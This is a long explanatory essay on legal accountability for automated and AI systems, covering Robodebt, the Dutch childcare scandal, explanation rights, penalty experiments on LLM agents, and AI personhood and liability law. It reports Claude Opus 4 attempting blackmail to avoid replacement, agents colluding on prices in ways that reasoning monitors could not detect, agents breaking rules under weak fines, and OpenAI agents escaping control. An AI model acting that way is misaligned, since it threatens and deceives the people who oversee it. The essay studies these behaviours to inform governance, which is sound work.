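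Members of the welfare appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. But each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings. In 2019 legal aid lawyers brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton, and the department reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. They brought another for Deanna Amato, and that November the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis.

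The government then promised refunds. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$112 million for the victims. He thought that ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw, but he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful and preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up".

New evidence emerged after Morrison's government lost the May 2022 election to the Labor Party, which had promised a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The commission uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the government had not produced in the class action. Victims could now allege misfeasance in public office, which means that officials harmed them by knowingly or recklessly acting beyond their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with A$475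 million in compensation, more than four times the earlier sum.

SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that about 125,000 people will share the new Robodebt class action settlement. They will receive an average of about A$3,500 each after the company that funded the litigation takes A$35 million. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments will not begin until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

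### Who was punished?

The Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that 12 public servants had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had run the department. Some of those under review had objected that the commission had no power to investigate former department heads, and Parliament had changed the law within weeks. But the commission still could not punish anyone who had left. Only four of the 12 were current staff. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for them, but one retired first.

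In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it did not refer either of them to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence, and key admissions they had made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court.

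No minister has received a formal penalty. The royal commission found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he failed to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. He rejects this, and points out in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the anti-corruption investigators found no corrupt conduct on his part. That finding doesn't settle whether he did his job properly, which is a matter for Parliament and voters. The Greens, an opposition party, complain in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) that the scheme's political architects escaped punishment.

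The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked the government to consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear route to review, and a body to audit the systems. More than three years later, Australia has neither. An independent MP introduced a bill on automated decisions in September 2026 (Kate Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own framework. Some official practice has changed. Under the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, a system that makes decisions under a statute needs express authority from Parliament, which Robodebt never had.

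### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal affected fewer people, but their debts were often much larger. The tax administration paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. It read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her share of the nursery bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit, perhaps €15,000. Officials labelled many parents grossly negligent or worse, and refused them an ordinary repayment plan for that reason.

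From 2013 officials used a risk model to help choose which claims to check. The model was trained on past claims to identify features associated with errors, and it used those features to score new claims. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand, but the model's output didn't include the reasons for a score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found its use discriminatory. Officials, not the model, set the debts under the all-or-nothing rule, and they also pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency.

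The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017 and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, also advised that it had acted wrongly and should pay, but her superiors ignored her. It took journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two persistent members of parliament, to reveal the scale of the problem. The courts were little help for most of this time, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The court later admitted that it had done so for too long.

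A Dutch parliamentary committee called the childcare benefits affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the whole government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party then won the most seats in the March election, and he stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the tax administration has immunity as an organ of the state. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, and later €3.7 million over a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters, but one part of the state was paying another.

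Compensation has been far more generous than in Australia, starting at €30,000 for each recognised victim. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, the authorities had accepted more than 40,000 of them, and the expected cost had passed €9 billion. Palmen had become the junior minister in charge of the work, which the government planned to continue until at least 2027. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the legislature, the government and the courts had all failed, and that a similar scandal could happen again.

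### What carries over to modern AI

Anyone with a year of payslips could find the error in Robodebt by redoing the calculation. Because the system made the same mistake about everyone, a single class action could deal with hundreds of thousands of debts. A language model that assessed benefit claims might make a different mistake in each case. Lawyers would then find it harder to show that the victims had a common complaint, and investigators might never establish why a particular claim was rejected.

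The same institutional failures would occur with new AI technologies. In both countries, the authorities made poor people prove their innocence, ignored their own lawyers, and continued after an outside body objected. None of this required complicated technology, and a more opaque system would make all three easier.

Victims also knew who had sent the demand, which Hugging Face might not have known about its own case if OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents. And a state cannot disappear or easily run out of money. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the ownerless agents in Veitch's argument, but they are relevant to his claims about law and democracy. They partly support those claims, since routine procedures that looked lawful harmed people for years and hardly any individual was held responsible. But courts declared the debts unlawful, and both states paid.

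### Can people demand reasons?

Under public law, people can challenge a government's automated system without proving that an official was corrupt or careless. In the United States, they mainly rely on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property.

Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit further crimes. It rated Loomis as high risk. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so he could check the answers that went into the program but not how it weighed them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that judges could consider the score if it did not determine the sentence and if they received a written warning about the program's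 limits, including the secrecy and the doubts about its treatment of minorities. This is a weak safeguard, because a general warning doesn't help a judge work out whether a particular score is unreliable.

A disabled woman in West Virginia had more success in court than Loomis. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how a contractor's secret algorithm cut her Medicaid support from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. The court found that the process lacked "ascertainable standards" and gave her no individual reasons. She probably fared better mainly because the algorithm had in effect set her budget, whereas a human judge had given other grounds for Loomis's sentence.

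European courts have also reviewed whole systems under human rights law. The Dutch government's SyRI program combined data on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud, and the authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Campaign groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the government had disclosed too little about the risk model for anyone to check it. The government did not appeal. The groups did not have to find anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because the law did not require the authorities to tell people about their risk reports.

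### The European right to an explanation

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It also entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The leading cases concern private companies, but the rules cover public bodies too.

Schufa, a German credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. Schufa said that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. If that were right, Schufa, which understood the score, would not have to explain it to her, and the lender would owe her an explanation it could not give. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies software to a government if officials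 routinely follow the software's recommendations.

In February 2025, the court explained what a company has to disclose about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that she was entitled to a clear account of which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Austria could not simply exempt trade secrets from this right. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interests against the company's.

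This is much stronger than the position in *Loomis*, because the company no longer decides alone what is secret. But by then the woman had been fighting over a €10 contract for more than six years. An explanation of one refusal also would not have shown a Robodebt victim that hundreds of thousands of others had the same problem.

### Is existing administrative law enough?

The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that government use of machine learning is largely compatible with existing American law. *Regulating by Robot* (2017) compares a machine-learning system to a measuring instrument. Officials still choose what it should optimise and remain responsible for using it, so they have not handed their power to a machine. In due process cases, American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of better procedures. An algorithm that makes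 fewer mistakes than human officials can do well on that test. The law also does not demand a perfect explanation. In later work, they argue that an agency can usually give adequate reasons by disclosing the system's purpose, its data and the results of tests on its accuracy.

Their standard is stricter than it may sound. If the Australian government had checked a few hundred debts calculated from averaged income against people's payslips and published the results, Robodebt could hardly have survived.

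Katyal is less confident, because three trends together weaken judicial review. Private contractors take over work that officials used to do, software predicts what people will do, and automation removes people's chances to object. The Constitution binds governments much more tightly than companies, and suppliers can invoke trade secrecy. She also revives an old justification for judicial review, that courts should protect minorities whom the political majority ignores. Minorities are also often missing from training data, or appear in it mainly through past discrimination. In Pennsylvania, a tool that screened families for child welfare services used data on referrals, and Black families were more likely to be referred over something as minor as a missed doctor's appointment. American constitutional law generally requires proof of discriminatory intent, which a tool's designer may not have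 had.

Courts may also not treat a computer's output as a decision. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that the standards for giving reasons and for judicial review remain tied to human officials. An Australian case shows how this can hurt someone. In December 2014 the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that seemed to settle his tax debt without further interest, and he relied on it. In 2018 two of three federal judges held that the letter was not a decision because no official had made up their mind. The dissenting judge thought the law had to adapt to the technology. Parliament can fix this by declaring that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as several Australian statutes already do.

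Ordinary legal rules were enough to condemn Robodebt, and the tribunal applied them correctly for years, which supports Coglianese and Lehr's view of the law. But the law did not protect people in time, which supports the critics. The reasons were not quite Katyal's, since the government had designed the scheme itself and had no supplier's secrets to protect. Instead, review depended on appeals by individuals, who often lacked the money or knowledge to bring them. The British judge Sales (2019), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, concludes that individual rights will not be enough where the imbalance between individuals and the government is this great. He proposes that outsiders examine a system before the government uses it and review it regularly afterwards.

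### Language models in government

Governments have adopted language models faster than anyone has reviewed them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that generative AI uses at the agencies it examined had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. The count doesn't show whether any of those uses harmed anyone.

The same year, two American federal judges had to explain rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. Opposing lawyers had found the errors because they knew the cases and read the rulings closely. Senator Charles Grassley asked whether AI had caused the errors. In October the judges replied that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, a search tool built on language models. They had already withdrawn the rulings, and both tightened their procedures.

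Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had used a language model, and its report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. The academic Christopher Rudge noticed the errors, and in October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

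## Can law act on an AI system directly?

The remedies described so far all apply to a human, a company or a government. The third step of Veitch's argument is that sanctions cannot influence an autonomous AI system. He conflates three claims: that AI systems cannot suffer punishment, that they do not respond to the prospect of a penalty, and that nobody can build them to follow rules.

Nobody knows whether an AI system could suffer, so the law can't assume that it would. Deleting a model does nothing for a victim who wants the wrongdoer to feel the punishment. But courts also punish people to stop them from offending again, and this is easier with software because a developer can retire a model permanently, as OpenAI did with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, while prisoners are usually released. Punishment can also deter an actor that has goals and some foresight, even if it has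 no feelings. A chess program, for example, will drop a plan that loses its queen without fearing the loss.

### Do penalties change what agents do?

An actor that cares only about profit will obey a rule if the chance of being caught times the cost of the sanction is at least as large as the profit from breaking the rule. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) write this as pS ≥ Δπ in *Institutional AI*.

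In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how twelve language models respond to stated penalties. Each model played a purchasing chatbot at a simulated company and was told to watch costs. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. For an order of toner cartridges, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

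When the rule was a plain command with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount that breaking the rule saved. A fine of that size would deter a profit-maximiser only if an audit were certain. Five models still obeyed every time, but the compliance rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

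Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of Israeli nurseries, where more parents came late after the nurseries began fining them for it. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. With 25 runs per condition, small differences between models may be due to chance, but a drop of 66 percentage points is far too large for that.

Gemini's behaviour is better described as following instructions than as deterrence. The chatbot had been told to save the company money, and the company would have paid any fine. For many legal purposes, following such instructions is enough. If a company tells its agents to limit its costs, a government can influence the agents by fining the company, provided the fine is large and likely enough.

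Price-setting experiments come closer to penalising the agent itself. In Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds and could not talk to each other. Garra scored the prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. One version of the instructions told the agents not to undermine profitability, while the other reminded them that undercutting their competitor usually sells more.

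| | "Protect profitability" instructions | "Lower prices sell more" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Deductions from profits for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |

The deductions worked better than the warning on the agents that were overcharging. But nobody had told the agents about the deductions, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. They responded to the loss of profit rather than being deterred by a threat. Changing the instructions lowered prices more than the deductions did. Garra ran each combination only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

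Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested announced penalties on AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents ran pairs of firms that each sold two products and could collude by taking one product each. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs with no rule and in 44% of the 90 runs where the instructions contained a written ban. It fell to 6% in another 90 runs, where an automated authority issued warnings, fined firms at least 35% of a round's profits, and suspended persistent offenders. The authority imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, so the threat of a fine often didn't deter the agents until they had paid some. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices that told each firm its status and how to recover it.

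Penalties do not always work, even when agents experience them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a pricing game much like Garra's, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. When a second AI model fined them, they still charged $1.64. Telling them to avoid collusion and penalties raised the price to $1.96, apparently because the extra instructions confused the model. The much more capable GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

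A threat to the system itself can also backfire. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 was given access to a fictional company's emails showing that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the result suggests that a model can respond to the prospect of a penalty by threatening whoever would impose it.

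Penalties therefore change how AI systems behave, and Veitch is wrong if he denies this. He is closer to the truth if he means only that penalties don't reliably make these systems obey.

### Can developers build agents that follow rules?

The purchasing experiment gives some reason for optimism, since most of the models obeyed a plain command perfectly. Unlike the horse in Veitch's comparison, a model can switch suppliers because of an environmental regulation.

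The obedience was fragile, however. Okamoto and colleagues also tried a version in which the chatbot learned only that a regulation existed and was weakly enforced. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model followed the regulation more than 9% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked, only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, recovered completely. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey.

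Agents do worse when they have to recognise the legal problem themselves. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models innocent-sounding office tasks that they could carry out legally or illegally under EU law, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. The models acted legally in 38% to 55% of runs. Adding the text of the relevant legislation made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested this way. These models are now well behind the best, but among the three sizes of Qwen 3 in the test, the larger ones did not tend to act legally more often.

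Developers can also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, without instructing or threatening it. No court can do anything like this to a human offender. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with collusion and adjusted them while the model was running. The average price fell to $1.49, almost the competitive level.

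The same adjustment in the opposite direction produced the strongest collusion in the study. Other AI models that read the agents' written reasoning could not tell the two apart. This would be a problem for a competition authority, which normally looks for emails or minutes that reveal an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* recommends that agents pass tests of their behaviour before they make decisions in real markets.

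### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that legislatures should require AI agents to refuse to break the law, at least where the stakes are high. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. Earlier scholars who considered programming computers to obey laws assumed that somebody would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues say this is no longer necessary because AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability.

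O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about governments. If a minister orders an official to search the tax records of her political opponents, the official may refuse, partly because he could go to prison. An AI agent that obeys every order, which they call an "AI henchman", would carry out the search. Suing the government afterwards may not help, because immunity often protects the state and its officials.

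*The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that agency law assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law. This duty prevents an employer from profiting by getting an employee to do illegal work. An employer who replaces the employee with software no longer faces that check.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. This would not make an agent a full legal person, because a duty not to break into computers doesn't come with a right to own property or vote. Even if nobody could punish an agent for breaching a duty, the duty would give developers a standard to design for and regulators a standard to test against, and a government could refuse to use agents that failed to meet it. It would also answer Veitch's claim that no court can call an agent's act illegal, because the legislature would have declared the act illegal.

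Following existing law would not prevent every harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when humans do them but dangerous when AI systems do them much faster or on a much larger scale. An agent would also need a way to handle unclear law. A hospital agent that refused to release insulin whenever it was unsure about a data protection rule could kill someone. O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

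More seriously, the proposal works only if developers cooperate or a government can compel them to. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, as Perplexity did to remove the Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1. A criminal could retrain a model in the same way so that it no longer follows the law.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Some scholars and politicians would let people sue the AI system itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission did not take up the idea. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting it.

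The strongest practical objection to making a robot an "electronic person" is that a robot without money would shield its maker. If a court ordered a robot that owned nothing to pay a patient $5 million, the patient could not collect, and the manufacturer could argue that the robot was the right defendant. A legislature could require each electronic person to have assets or insurance, but it could also require the manufacturer to insure the robot, without making the robot a legal person.

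### Giving AI something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI systems some rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers a future AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans. As things stand, humans could switch it off or retrain it at any time, however well it behaved, so it would have little reason to behave well and might have a reason to act against humans first. Salib and Goldstein would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. A system that was gaining from trade would then have something to lose from a conflict.

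Suppose an AI agent could steal $5,000 with a 20% chance of being caught. If it owns nothing, a fine won't deter it. If it has $50,000 that a court would take, the theft has an expected cost of $10,000, and a profit-maximising agent would not commit it. For this to work, the agent must want the money for something, but it doesn't need to feel the fear or loyalty that Veitch thinks punishment requires.

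But this works only for agents with lasting goals. An agent created for one afternoon's task has no future income to protect. Owning property also gives an agent power, since it can buy computers and hire people. And an agent free to choose where it does business may avoid places where courts could punish it. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on simulated societies of AI agents, describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished freeloaders or one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents built on reasoning models consistently joined the other group and exploited it.

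### Personhood as a practical tool

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. On this view, a legislature could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote. Nor would anyone have to settle whether an AI system is conscious before deciding whether people can sue it.

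Leibo and colleagues' main precedent for acting on an AI system directly is the arrest of ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country, so maritime law allows a claimant to bring a case against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

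Alexander and colleagues reject part of this comparison. They say that a case against a ship is a device for deciding the rights of absent or unknown owners, and does not make the ship a person. American courts have used the same device against 422 casks of wine. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an agent's funds without making the agent a person, which considerably weakens the case for personhood.

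In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes using ordinary company law. Each AI system would act through an operating company with a limited purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. Brensing says a pilot with limited companies in the EU is under development. The arrangement would give claimants a named defendant with a bank account. But Brensing also wants the holding company to bear the ultimate liability, so it would matter much more to a victim seeking compensation than the AI system's legal status.

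Company law may already let an AI system act as a legal person in practice. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that someone in the United States could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw as a member. The company would then have no human members but could still own property and make contracts. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to reveal their real owners have partly dealt with this problem. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the main American law of this kind.

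Veitch thinks that making an AI system a legal person would be a category mistake, because the system cannot bear a person's responsibilities. The usual reply, that a company cannot feel guilt either, is weaker than it looks, because the law controls a company through the people who act for it. Alexander and colleagues point out that even a river with legal personality is represented by a group of humans. An AI system with no humans acting for it would be a new kind of legal person. Personhood for such a system is therefore untested, but it isn't meaningless, and a court could still take the system's money.

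### Agents without an owner

The case for acting on an AI system directly is strongest when there is nobody else to act on. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running for years, and then it harms someone.

Decentralised networks could make such an agent harder to stop. The agent would hold the cryptographic keys to its own money and pay for computers around the world to run it. Special hardware could prevent even the owners of those computers from reading the keys or changing the program. Hu and colleagues describe this as "machine sovereignty".

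In the passages that Veitch quotes, Hu and colleagues describe what the technology makes possible, but they do not report an agent that defied a court. None of the AI break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 seems to have involved an agent without an owner. OpenAI's agents escaped its control for days, but OpenAI could still be sued. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had a human operator, though an anonymous one. Those cases make an ownerless agent more plausible, but it is still a prediction.

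Such an agent would also depend on the people who own the computers it runs on, and perhaps on people who exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money. A court can order a data centre to switch it off or an exchange to freeze its account. These orders would work better against a large model that needs expensive chips than against a small one that could run on thousands of home computers in different countries.

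The closest real precedent concerns a cryptocurrency program, not an AI system. Tornado Cash runs on the Ethereum blockchain and mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop its core code. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because code that nobody could own or control was not "property" under the relevant statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the code is still running.

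This is better evidence for Veitch than anything in his article, because a legal category actually failed to fit autonomous software. But the judges were interpreting one statute, which Congress could amend. Courts could also still try the people who built the program. A Dutch court sentenced one developer to more than five years in prison in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Neither prosecution would have been possible if the developers had been dead or unknown.

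An ownerless agent would be harder to arrest than a ship, because it can have copies on many computers, and seizing one computer would leave the other copies running. Freezing its money may be more effective, since the agent can copy its code but not its funds.

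## Which changes to liability law would help?

Ownerless agents are still hypothetical, and companies are behind nearly all the AI systems that have harmed people so far. Victims can lose in court because they cannot prove what went wrong inside the software, and even if they win, the company may be unable to pay. The European Union has changed its law to make proof easier. American politicians have proposed wider changes, and scholars have more radical ideas for dealing with companies that could do more harm than they could pay for.

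### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaced the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It is a directive, so member states must write it into their own law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*. As before, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care.

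Lawyers had long argued about whether the old rules covered software. The new rules do, including software used over the internet, and they treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

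This almost directly answers Andreas Matthias, who thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour its maker could not foresee. It also answers the second step of Veitch's argument, that no legal category fits what an autonomous system does. The court has to decide whether the product was safe enough, and it can do that without deciding whether the machine acted legally.

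If the patient in the insulin case sues the developer of the hospital's agent, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The judge can require the developer to present the evidence in a form the patient can understand, and can limit who sees any trade secrets. This gives the patient some of the explanation that Bovens's test requires.

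The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If none of these applies but the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused her injury. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

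This could help a lot in countries where courts normally require a high degree of probability, and less where they already ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. It might not help at all if the missing precaution would have had only a 40% chance of preventing the failure, since that is hard to describe as likely.

The directive has a simple solution to the problem of many hands. If a supplier built a defective model into the hospital's software, the patient can claim her whole loss from either the supplier or the model's developer, and leave them to divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. Veitch points out that software crosses borders easily, but when a product is on sale in the EU, this rule often gives the injured person someone to sue there.

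Manufacturers cannot use their terms of service to exclude or cap this liability, which removes one of the legal protections Veitch complains about. They also cannot make an unsafe product count as safe merely by listing its dangers. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, including how children are likely to behave. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would therefore be harder to make in Europe, although a court can still reduce compensation if the victim was at fault.

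### What the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the destruction of personal data, such as family photographs. Lost money, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not count on their own, so people in the position of Jake Moffatt or Derek Mobley would have to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article, contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving the bank's customers to bear losses from an AI agent, but the directive gives those customers no claim for that money.

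Hugging Face could not have used these rules either, because it is a company and its servers were business property. OpenAI had also never put the prototype on the market, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

Manufacturers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. AI developers will probably rely on it often. Whether it succeeds will depend on how precisely a court describes the defect, much as foreseeability does in negligence. A member state may remove the defence for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it, so it could do this for AI agents.

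The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer shares such a model online and a company builds it into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers, because the directive applies to free products if their supply is commercial.

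### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which in many countries can cover financial loss and discrimination. If a claimant proved that a company had breached its duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. A rejected job applicant would have gained much more from the directive than from the product rules.

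The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The break-ins of 2026 revived the argument, and in a European Parliament debate that October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover the testing and development of AI, which would bring in cases like Hugging Face's that existing law would not cover. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also notes growing concern about harm that occurs before a system goes on sale.

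Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act does little for victims, because it lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation, and many of its duties do not yet apply.

### Proposals in Congress

The broadest liability bill in the United States is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and has since gained more sponsors, but Congress has not passed it.

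The bill would treat AI as a product, settling the argument over whether it is one. Victims could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for that kind of defect. The bill's definition of "design" includes a system's unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that they weren't part of its product.

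It covers several kinds of loss that the EU directive excludes:

| Loss | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional distress without a recognised illness | Not on its own | Yes |
| Money lost through an AI agent's mistake | Not on its own | Yes |
| Damage to reputation | Not on its own | Yes |
| Damage to a company's servers | No | Yes |

The customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could therefore have a claim, but she might still struggle to prove it. To prove that the design was defective, she would usually have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative that reduced the risk, which may require expensive experts. The bill helps by letting a court infer a defect when the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposed.

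The law could make the deployer pay if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A patient would then have someone to sue even if the hospital had downloaded its software from an anonymous programmer. But a small clinic could be ruined by liability for a defect it had no way to find, so clinics might avoid free models altogether.

The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) criticises the bill for relying on supposed facts that no court had established, such as its finding that teenagers had died after a chatbot exploited them. The criticism of the wording is fair, but legislators do not have to wait for a verdict before they regulate a danger. The blog also points out that the bill lacks a separate claim for manufacturing defects, but such a claim would rarely help someone harmed by AI.

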